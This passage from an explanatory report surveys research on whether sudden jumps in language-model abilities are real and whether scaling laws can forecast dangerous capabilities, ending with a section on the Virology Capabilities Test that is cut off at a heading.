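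Another example shows that a model's failure on a test does not rule out the capability in larger models. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given a single worked example, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training method might be the reason. Google then trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same design, with about eight times as much computing, and it did much better than guessing. The earlier models had failed because they were too small, rather than because of a built-in limit.

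Wei and colleagues also raised the objection that later became central to the dispute, that a score can hide gradual improvement if a long answer earns credit only when every part is right. On six tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answer even while their scores stayed near chance. They did not think this fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only has to choose an option. They also could not tell from the gradual improvement at what size a model's score would jump.

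### The mirage argument

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed this objection into a theory that they could test. Suppose a model with *N* parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, gets each token of an answer right with probability

*p* = e^(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*),

where *c* is positive and *α* is negative, so *p* rises smoothly towards 1 as models grow. If the answer has *L* tokens and errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is *p*^*L*, and the average number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*). For an answer that needs 30 correct steps, the two measures look very different:

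| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |

When only complete answers are scored, a model can appear unable to do a task that its successor three versions later usually gets right, even if counting wrong steps would have shown progress from the start. Small tests make the jump look more sudden. At 80% accuracy per step, a model gets about one in 800 answers right on a 30-step task, so it has an 88% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions.

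Schaeffer and colleagues first tried changing the metric. They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for exact answers, scores on problems with longer answers showed the familiar jump as the models got larger. They then scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, and scores improved smoothly.

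Next they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more test questions. This showed that the small models did better than chance and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps in models that process images, where nobody had reported any. One set of models compressed photographs and rebuilt them, and their average error fell smoothly as the models grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every character in a sequence correctly.

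"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the original examples of sudden jumps. Two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, the score goes from 0 to 1 when the probability of the right one rises from 49% to 51%. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the score on the whole test jumps. On tasks where LaMDA had shown jumps under this rule, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities. The 92% figure would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two rules anyway.

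These tests show that scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump, as it did for GPT-3's arithmetic, but not that scoring explains every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may still have emergent abilities. A report from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, went further, giving Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

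### Jumps that survive finer scoring

If scoring alone caused sudden jumps, a continuous measure should always remove them. To test this, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, because a small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less.

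On eight of the 12 sets of questions, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were school and professional examinations and mathematical word problems, models scored at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2. This threshold was the same for models of different sizes.

Du and colleagues then rescored the examination questions with continuous measures. The probability that models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the tipping point. The Brier score began improving earlier, but this was misleading. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a 25% chance gets a Brier score of

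0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75,

where lower is better. Until the tipping point, the models did no better than that. They had become less confident in wrong answers without learning to recognize right ones.

This is a good reply to the mirage argument for examinations, but a weaker one for word problems, which take several steps and which Du and colleagues did not rescore. Scores also climb gradually after the tipping point as the loss falls, rather than jumping. Extending the flat part of the curve would give a badly wrong forecast, but a developer who tested often enough could see scores rise above chance well before they became high. The figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained on similar text, split into tokens in the same way.

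### Luck in training

Most studies of scale train only one model of each size, so a jump in ability could come from either size or luck. A model starts training from random numbers, set by a "seed". In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from 200 different seeds at each size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

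At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. Picking one model of each size could therefore produce a sudden jump or a fairly smooth line, depending on the random seeds. The share of models that succeeded, meaning they had more than 20% accuracy, mostly rose gradually with size. The groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error. However, success did begin abruptly at a minimum size, below which no model succeeded. Most models just above that size still failed, but some succeeded.

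The researchers found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training it from scratch 80 times would have taken too much computation, so they reset part of its last layers in 80 different ways and retrained it on news articles mixed with exam questions. When the questions made up 10% of the text, some models scored close to 0% and the rest scored 25% or more. A version three times as large learned consistently from the same mixture. But guessing among four options gives 25% on average, so the main difference between the groups was whether a model had learned to answer in the required format. This supports the claim that luck can produce a jump, but it is weak evidence about whether models gain knowledge in the same way.

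If luck helps determine whether a training run produces a dangerous ability, finding that one model lacks it would be only weak evidence that other models of the same size lack it too. Suppose a training run has a 10% chance of producing the ability at one model size, and 30%, 60% and 90% chances at the next three sizes. A company that trains one model of each size will probably see the ability appear suddenly. Even if its model of the second size lacks the ability, ten other companies that each independently trained one model of that size would have a 97% chance of producing at least one with it.

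### Jumps during training

Abilities can also appear suddenly within a single training run. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes a network trained on a kind of division. Long after it had learned to answer its training examples correctly, its accuracy on new ones rose quite sharply from near chance to perfect.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for sudden jumps in ability in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each from a different random seed. On simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence of digits, they tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, rather than marking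 answers right or wrong.

That probability stayed very small for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of the 143,000-step run, these copies were 1,000 steps apart. The timing varied from seed to seed, but the jump came earlier on average in larger models. All ten models at the two largest sizes learned the repetition task, but some smaller models never did.

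Baherwani and colleagues also identified what had changed inside the models. A language model has many attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens influence its next prediction. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy saved just after the jump and put them into the copy saved just before it. This alone gave the earlier copy most of the new ability. A scoring rule could not have produced that result, so for these tasks the jump was a real change in the model.

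It is unclear how far this applies to dangerous abilities. The models were tiny by current standards, the tasks were simple, and the main experiments tracked one prompt at a time. A broad skill may appear more gradually across thousands of different prompts.

### How many jumps make a smooth curve

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as models grow, which seems hard to reconcile with abrupt learning. Baherwani and colleagues favor an explanation that Michaud and colleagues proposed earlier, in which a model learns a huge number of separate skills, each one suddenly. On this account, each skill helps with only a small part of the text, so learning it barely changes the average loss.

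Imagine that models learn the most useful skills first and that the *k*th skill removes a share 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of the avoidable loss. The first removes a half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. After *n* skills, the share still left is

1/(*n* + 1).

When a model learns its 100th skill, the remaining loss falls from 1/100 to 1/101 of its starting value, a drop of about 1% that would be almost invisible on a graph of the loss. But if a task depends entirely on that skill, the model goes from failing the task to succeeding at it.

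Baherwani and colleagues observed this in a small model that learned to calculate 16 output bits, each from a different combination of three input bits. The total loss fell in visible steps, and they traced one step to the moment the model learned the rule for a single bit. With thousands of rules instead of 16, the steps would blend into a smooth curve. Zhao and colleagues found a related contrast in the retrained Qwen models, whose training loss varied smoothly from seed to seed while their loss on the exam questions formed clusters.

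A smooth loss curve therefore can't settle the dispute, and neither can steady gains on a broad benchmark, which averages over many skills. If a dangerous task depends on one rare skill that the benchmark hardly tests, the ability to do that task could still appear suddenly while the benchmark score rises steadily.

### Warning signs and actual harm

The dispute tends to merge the question of whether a finer metric could have given warning of a jump with the question of whether the harm arrives suddenly. In the 30-step example, counting wrong steps does give warning. But if the harm requires all 30 steps to succeed, its chance still rises from 4% to 74% while accuracy per step improves by only nine percentage points. Getting 90% of the steps right does not cause 90% of the damage, because a single wrong step makes the whole procedure fail. All-or-nothing scoring matches the danger in such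 a case, and partial credit would make the increase in risk look much smaller than it is.

Other harms grow in proportion to ability. If a model writes fraudulent messages and the share of people it deceives doubles, the damage roughly doubles too. For these harms, a smooth metric measures the danger better, and a pass mark would show a sudden jump in the score without a matching jump in harm.

Many dangerous tasks lie in between, because people can retry or correct mistakes. The table shows the chance of completing all 30 steps at least once in three situations. These figures hold if attempts are independent and, for the last column, if someone can recognize a wrong step and have the model redo it once.

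| Accuracy per step | One attempt | Twenty attempts | One attempt, with each wrong step redone once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 29% |
| 90% | 4% | 58% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% | 99% | 93% |
| 99% | 74% | almost 100% | 99.7% |

If a model can retry the whole task, the abrupt rise in success still happens, but at a lower level of ability. Checking each step makes the task feasible at much lower accuracy. This helps more with hacking, which gives quick feedback, than with laboratory work. That difference matters for the biology trial discussed later. Two dangerous tasks with the same number of steps could therefore become feasible at very different levels of ability.

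A developer needs to measure both accuracy per step, to see a change coming, and success on the whole task, to judge how serious it would be. Accuracy per step is useful only if someone has divided the task into the right steps and can score them. Finer measures can also fail to warn of a jump. In the Pythia experiments, even the probability of the correct token gave little sign beforehand. Predicting when a jump will happen is a separate problem, which researchers have approached through scaling laws.

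### Long tasks and Ord's half-life

The multi-step arithmetic also shows how a benchmark can hide progress. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of making no mistakes. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete half the time is about

ln(0.5)/ln(*p*).

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, and most people would call it saturated, yet the model can now handle tasks ten times as long. Progress towards a threshold that requires long tasks can therefore be rapid even when the benchmark score has nearly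 stopped rising.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizons. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in the time a skilled person would need. This is a constant hazard rate, as in radioactive decay. For a model with a 50% time horizon *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

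P(success) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

An agent's success rate halves with each added time horizon, from 50% on tasks of length *h* to 25% at 2*h* and 12.5% at 3*h*. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also gives the horizon at other levels of reliability. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. If horizons double every seven months, the first model to reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length comes about three and a half years after the first to reach 50%. If they double every 3.6 months, the more recent rate, the delay is 22 months.

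When Ord wrote, METR's best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. His formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had estimated 15, and the difference was within the margin of error. Across the models Ord examined, the formula fitted about as well as METR's curve, although it has only one adjustable number and METR's has two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many smaller ones that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

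A good fit does not prove that account, because another model explains the data about as well. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, treats the length of a task as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. In this model, longer tasks are harder as a whole, and their success rates need not come from multiplying the chances of succeeding at each of many small steps.

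### Evidence against a constant failure rate

In the GPT-5 results described earlier, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and always failed on another third. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If GPT-5 had been equally likely to fail each of these tasks, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 7% of them and failed all six on fewer than 5%. The tasks must therefore differ greatly in difficulty for the model, even when people need about the same time for them. This also limits what retrying can achieve, because an attacker gains little from twenty attempts at a task the model always fails.

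In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had added a number *k* to the formula, which can be written as

P(success) = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*).

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Every AI model in the data had a *k* below 1, typically around 0.6, and for people it was about 0.37. The table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

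| Length of task | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Compared with Ord's original model, agents do better on tasks beyond their horizon and worse on shorter ones. The 80% horizon becomes about 15% of the 50% horizon instead of a third.

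Ord pointed out in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks makes the overall failure rate fall as agents work, even if they don't become more reliable. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one. With equal numbers of both, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The overall failure rate falls after the first hour because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, although the rate for each kind stays the same.

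When Sinha and colleagues controlled the difficulty of a task, some models became less reliable as it went on. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made at least one mistake. Its accuracy on individual turns also declined. When the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, models made more new mistakes, and larger models were just as susceptible. Models that reason in writing before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

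The shape of the curve matters most far from the 50% horizon, where there is the least data. Ord compared the new formula with METR's curve, which fits slightly better, and found that the two estimates of the 99% horizon differed by a factor of 20. He concluded that horizons at such high reliability are very uncertain. A developer therefore cannot safely infer from a 50% horizon how often a model would complete a short task on which almost no failures are acceptable.

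The uncertainty also affects tasks longer than the horizon. Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon for the best public models. On a dangerous task that would take a skilled person 100 hours, a model with that horizon would succeed about 8% of the time if its failure rate were constant, but about 22% of the time if *k* were 0.6 for these models too.

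## Can scaling laws predict an ability before any model shows it?

A sudden jump in ability would be less dangerous if developers knew roughly when to expect it. Their main tool for this is the scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, data or computing power. Developers fit the formula to small models and use it to predict the results of a larger model they have not trained yet. These forecasts are often good once the small models have some of the ability. But if the small models all score at chance, their scores contain almost no information about when a larger model will do better.

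### From computing power to loss to score

Most forecasts work in two stages, because loss is easier to predict than scores. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, first predict the loss with the formula

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*.

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, and *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other letters are constants that a computer fits to the small models. Training takes about 6*ND* operations. If a developer divides its computing power *C* between model size and data in the way that gives the lowest loss, the formula becomes

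*L*(*C*) = *G*/*C*^*γ* + *E*.

The second stage converts the loss into a score with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = *b* + *a*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))).

Accuracy stays near chance while the loss is high, rises fastest around *L*₀ and levels off when the loss is low. Bhagia and colleagues use the model's loss on the test's correct answers, which usually predicts the score better than its loss on general text.

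Errors can enter at both stages. The table shows two possible curves for a test with four options per question. Both start at 25% and have the same steepness (*k* = −10) but different midpoints.

| Loss | Score if the midpoint is 1.0 | Score if the midpoint is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| 1.05 | 53% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 72% | 39% |

Even with the right curve, a small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted score. If the midpoint is 1.0 and the developer predicts a loss of 0.95 when the true figure is 1.05, it will expect a score of 72% and get 53%. The second stage is a bigger problem if every small model has a loss of 1.5 or more. At those losses, the curves differ by less than half a percentage point, while random error on a 1,000-question test is about 1.4 points. The developer therefore can't tell which curve is right, or whether a model with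 a loss of 0.95 will score 72% or 39%.

To test the method, Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The small models used about 1% of the computing power that the large ones did. On four of the eight tasks, the predictions for both large models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. The average error across all eight was about 4 points. The worst predictions were for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the first stage overestimated the loss and the predicted scores were about 17% too low.

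The forecasters had some warning of which tasks would be hard to predict, because the second stage tended to be less accurate when a small model's loss on a task fluctuated a lot near the end of training. Models cannot reliably pick a lettered option until they have several billion parameters, so lettered questions would have been a much weaker measure of the same knowledge in small models. The forecasters instead counted the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

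Some researchers skip the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, call the result *Q*, and fit

−ln(*Q*) = *A*/*C*^*α*.

Krajewski and colleagues predicted benchmark scores in one step, which they argue works better than using two stages because the errors of two stages compound. On 12 benchmarks, their average error was 2 points for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power as those used for the fit. Bhagia and colleagues had found that one-step prediction worked worse, with errors of more than 30 points. But they used a different formula and predicted much further ahead, since their largest model took about 200 times as much computing power as any of their small ones. The two studies therefore don't establish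 which method is better at long range. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can't predict an ability that no model has shown yet.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known forecast from a scaling law is OpenAI's for GPT-4. Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Technical Report*, describe how the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. Before training finished, OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, using models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It assumed that

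−(average of ln(pass rate)) = *A*/*C*^*k*,

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed.

Researchers can use a formula like this to make a useful forecast about an ability that is still barely measurable. Suppose a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves −ln(pass rate). Three such increases would raise the pass rate from 0.1% to about 3%, then 18%, then 42%. Someone who gave each model only 20 attempts could mistake this smooth rise for a jump.

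The method needs some successes to measure. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts, and it left out the 15 hardest, where a forecast of a new ability would have been most useful. It sorted the remaining problems into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

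Achiam and colleagues also describe a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which performance was hard to predict. It tests whether a model can judge a bet by what the bettor knew at the time rather than by how the bet turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

### Why wrong answers matter

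Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict than loss partly because a model's answer depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). A model that gives the right option a 40% probability will choose it if the other three have 20% each, but not if one of them has 50%.

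The next table shows the probabilities that three models of increasing size assign to the answer options for one question. The probabilities do not add up to 1 because a language model also assigns some probability to other text.

| Model | Right option | Wrong options | Right option's share of the four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 40% | Correct |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.12, 0.02, 0.01 | 40% | Wrong |
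| Large | 0.30 | 0.15, 0.03, 0.02 | 60% | Correct |

The probability of the right option rises with each increase in model size, so the loss on the correct answer falls. The medium model still gets the question wrong because it also assigns more probability to one of the wrong options. Someone who predicted the loss perfectly would not foresee that wrong answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on 12 benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely the results tracked the computing power used in training. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when they used the log-probability of the right answer. Only about 40% did when they used the right answer's share of the probability given to all the listed options. Marking answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, the continuous measure used in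 the dispute over emergent abilities, did not restore it, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either. A shift in probability from one wrong option to another changes the result on some questions but not others, and these changes need not cancel. A forecaster could try to predict the probability of each wrong option separately. On most benchmarks these probabilities tend to rise with the probability of the right answer, but they can differ by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right answer. The problem affects multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge, but not tasks in which a program checks whether the model's code works.

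### How many tasks scale predictably?

The successes above could be exceptions. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had tested models on 46 common tasks. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) had a smooth relationship between loss and score that forecasters could extend to larger models.

The other 28 tasks were irregular in five ways. On some, larger models did worse. On others, scores rose and then fell, or the reverse. Some scores improved but were very noisy, and some showed no trend. On the rest, scores stayed low and then climbed steeply, which the researchers call "breakthrough" scaling. This pattern is the most worrying for a dangerous capability because early results would look reassuring.

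The 39% figure depends on the models and how the researchers tested them. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, had an irregular curve in Gadre and colleagues' data and a clean one in another team's. The teams used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second team's data because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that a dangerous capability will scale predictably. But it does mean that a developer who has seen a smooth trend on one test shouldn't assume there will be one on a new test.

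Better experiments may fix part of the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that scaling laws for loss hold even for models with only 4 million parameters, if researchers tune the training settings, such as the learning rate, much more thoroughly than usual. With four or 16 combinations of settings per model size, the researchers could not reliably fit a law. With 64 the law was clearly visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, so poor tuning can make a regular pattern look like noise.

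The same paper gives two reasons for caution. First, small errors in the fitted curve grow as it extends further from the data. When the researchers fitted the law to separate samples of 128 training runs per size, the curves agreed closely near the data but implied very different values for *E*, the loss that remains at unlimited scale. Second, models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities only if they had the same training data. Companies often change their data between generations, for instance by adding more code, so even a perfect forecast of loss may not reveal what the next model can do.

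### Comparing models from many developers

A single company trains only a few models of different sizes with the same method, which leaves large gaps in the curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, filled these gaps with 77 public models from 21 families. They assumed that all of them share a few underlying abilities, *S*, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into these abilities:

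*S* = *θ* × log(*C*) + *ν*, with a different *θ* and *ν* for each family

score = logistic(*β* × *S* + *α*), with the same *β* and *α* for every family.

Three underlying abilities, roughly general skill, reasoning and programming, accounted for about 97% of the variation across a set of standard benchmarks. Researchers can calculate *S* from a model's benchmark scores without knowing how much computing power went into the model, so outsiders can use the method even though companies often keep that figure secret.

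Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that earlier work had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, scores followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and data from the weaker models were enough to predict where the curve would rise. The team published its predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the four tasks fit those models well.

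Ruan and colleagues also used the method to accurately predict GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks from the results of weaker models. Programming scores were especially useful for this. Only a few models were strong enough to test the predictions on, so this result is less certain than the others.

The forecasts worked partly because some of the weaker models already did slightly better than chance. The method can detect early improvement that a single company with five models might miss, but it can't predict an ability when no model yet does better than chance. It also relies on the correlations between benchmarks described earlier, so a model's *S* may be a poor guide to its performance on a dangerous task that needs a skill the standard benchmarks don't measure.

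### Bringing an ability forward with fine-tuning

When all current models score at chance, a developer can train them further on the task itself. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more training examples make it appear earlier. They fitted the loss at which the ability appears, *E*, to the number of examples, *D*:

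*E*(*D*) = *k* × (ln *D*)^*α* + *c*.

They then extended the curve back to the handful of examples a user might put in a prompt. This let them forecast the loss at which a model will have the ability without fine-tuning.

The researchers tested this on four benchmarks, using saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when versions with 7 and 13 billion would rise above chance. All four predictions were close. They then removed the most advanced copies to see how early the method could work. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, it still worked using models trained with about a quarter of the computing power needed to rise above chance. On the other two benchmarks, it needed models trained with about half.

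If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, the 1.9-fold to 4.3-fold lead that Snell and colleagues achieved would give only three and a half to eight months' warning. OpenAI's thousandfold lead with GPT-4 was much larger, but it applied only to problems that small models could already solve occasionally.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS, on which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved almost nothing. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Nobody could check this, because Meta had not trained a Llama 2 model that large. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills. For a dangerous task, the developer would also need worked examples, and a model trained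 on them could itself be dangerous.

### Signs inside the model

A third approach is to look for changes inside a model that come before the ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. For example, if "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the model should predict "B". Induction first requires an attention head that attends to the previous token, and Howe used the formation of that head as an early warning of induction.

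Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the way through training. The order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the models acquired the ability. He used half of the runs to set a 300-step forecast window, and induction appeared within that window in all 15 of the others. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

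A useful alarm must also not go off when the ability will not appear. Howe tested this with blocked runs, in which he removed the repeated patterns from the training text so that the model would gain nothing from learning induction. The alarm went off in none of the ten runs. He then designed a new artificial language in which knowing the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs with this language, and its likelihood ratio fell to about 1.

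Howe fixed this by requiring both the attention head and an early improvement in copying repeated text to appear at the same check. The combined test gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and a median of 1,900 steps' notice in the others. With only ten blocked runs, though, even a true false-alarm rate of 26% would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. The warning time also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportion, which worked in all five new runs.

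These experiments show that a well-chosen internal sign can help predict an ability when the loss does not. But Howe knew which sign to look for because earlier research had explained how induction works. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how a model learns to plan an attack on a network. A company that trains one very large model also can't compare it with 30 others, although it could create blocked runs at a smaller scale.

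### Dangerous capabilities in frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from models that had only been pretrained, but companies now do much more training after that stage. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's programming or mathematics without lowering its pretraining loss. Two models with the same loss may then have very different abilities, which undermines the two-stage method because it predicts ability from loss. The faster progress of reasoning models since 2024 suggests that the effect is large. None of these studies fits a scaling law to reinforcement learning, so a forecast from pretraining alone could greatly overestimate how far away a threshold is.

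Tools and extra computing at the time of use also shift the curve, and there is some evidence that forecasters can allow for this. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict how much stronger ones would gain from writing out their reasoning before answering. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to repeated attempts at programming problems and predicted success rates for larger models and more attempts with an average error of about 3 points. In their data, extra attempts helped more when the model had more training, much as AISI found that newer models gained more from large token budgets. A forecast based on one attempt by a small model would therefore underestimate what a large model can do with many attempts. But independent attempts at short programming problems are much simpler than an agent's work over several days, in which each action depends on the last.

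For tasks that a computer can check, developers can at least look for very low success rates before the ability becomes a practical danger. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but a 99% chance in 5,000. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast depended on measuring rates like these, and the same approach could work for parts of hacking, such as writing an attack on a known software flaw. It is much less practical for biology, where each attempt may take a person weeks in a laboratory.

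## Did expert-level biology scores mean that AI could help novices in the laboratory?

Most evidence about AI in biology has come from written questions, because each attempt at a biological task can take a person weeks. In 2025, models overtook experts on some of the hardest questions, and a nonprofit ran a laboratory trial to find out whether such models could help novices. In the trial, the models helped much less than most forecasters had expected.

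### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many of them with images. The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed it with 57 virologists and published it in April 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) explains that many questions came from difficulties the virologists had in their own experiments, and that the question writers tried to make them hard to answer with a web search.

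OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, with access to the internet and only questions in their own fields to answer. o3 beat 94% of them, while GPT-4o, a model about a year older, had beaten 53%.

The scoring may exaggerate o3's lead over the experts. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the respondent has to pick out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Suppose a question has seven statements and errors are independent. Someone who judges each statement correctly 81% of the time gets full marks on 23% of questions, while someone who does so 89% of the time gets full marks on 44%. So o3 may have doubled the experts' score by being right about individual statements only slightly more often.

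Experts got most of the questions wrong, as they did on BioLP-Bench, so a low score would have been little evidence that a model lacked expert-level ability. AI Frontiers criticizes some companies for setting their thresholds for concern so high that a virologist might not reach them.

AI Frontiers also argues that publicly available AI virologists increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". A few hundred people have trained in the top virology programs, while hundreds of millions can use AI. That argument assumes that users gain the ability a model shows on the test. The test cannot establish whether they do, because it doesn't involve any users.

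### What experts thought the score would mean

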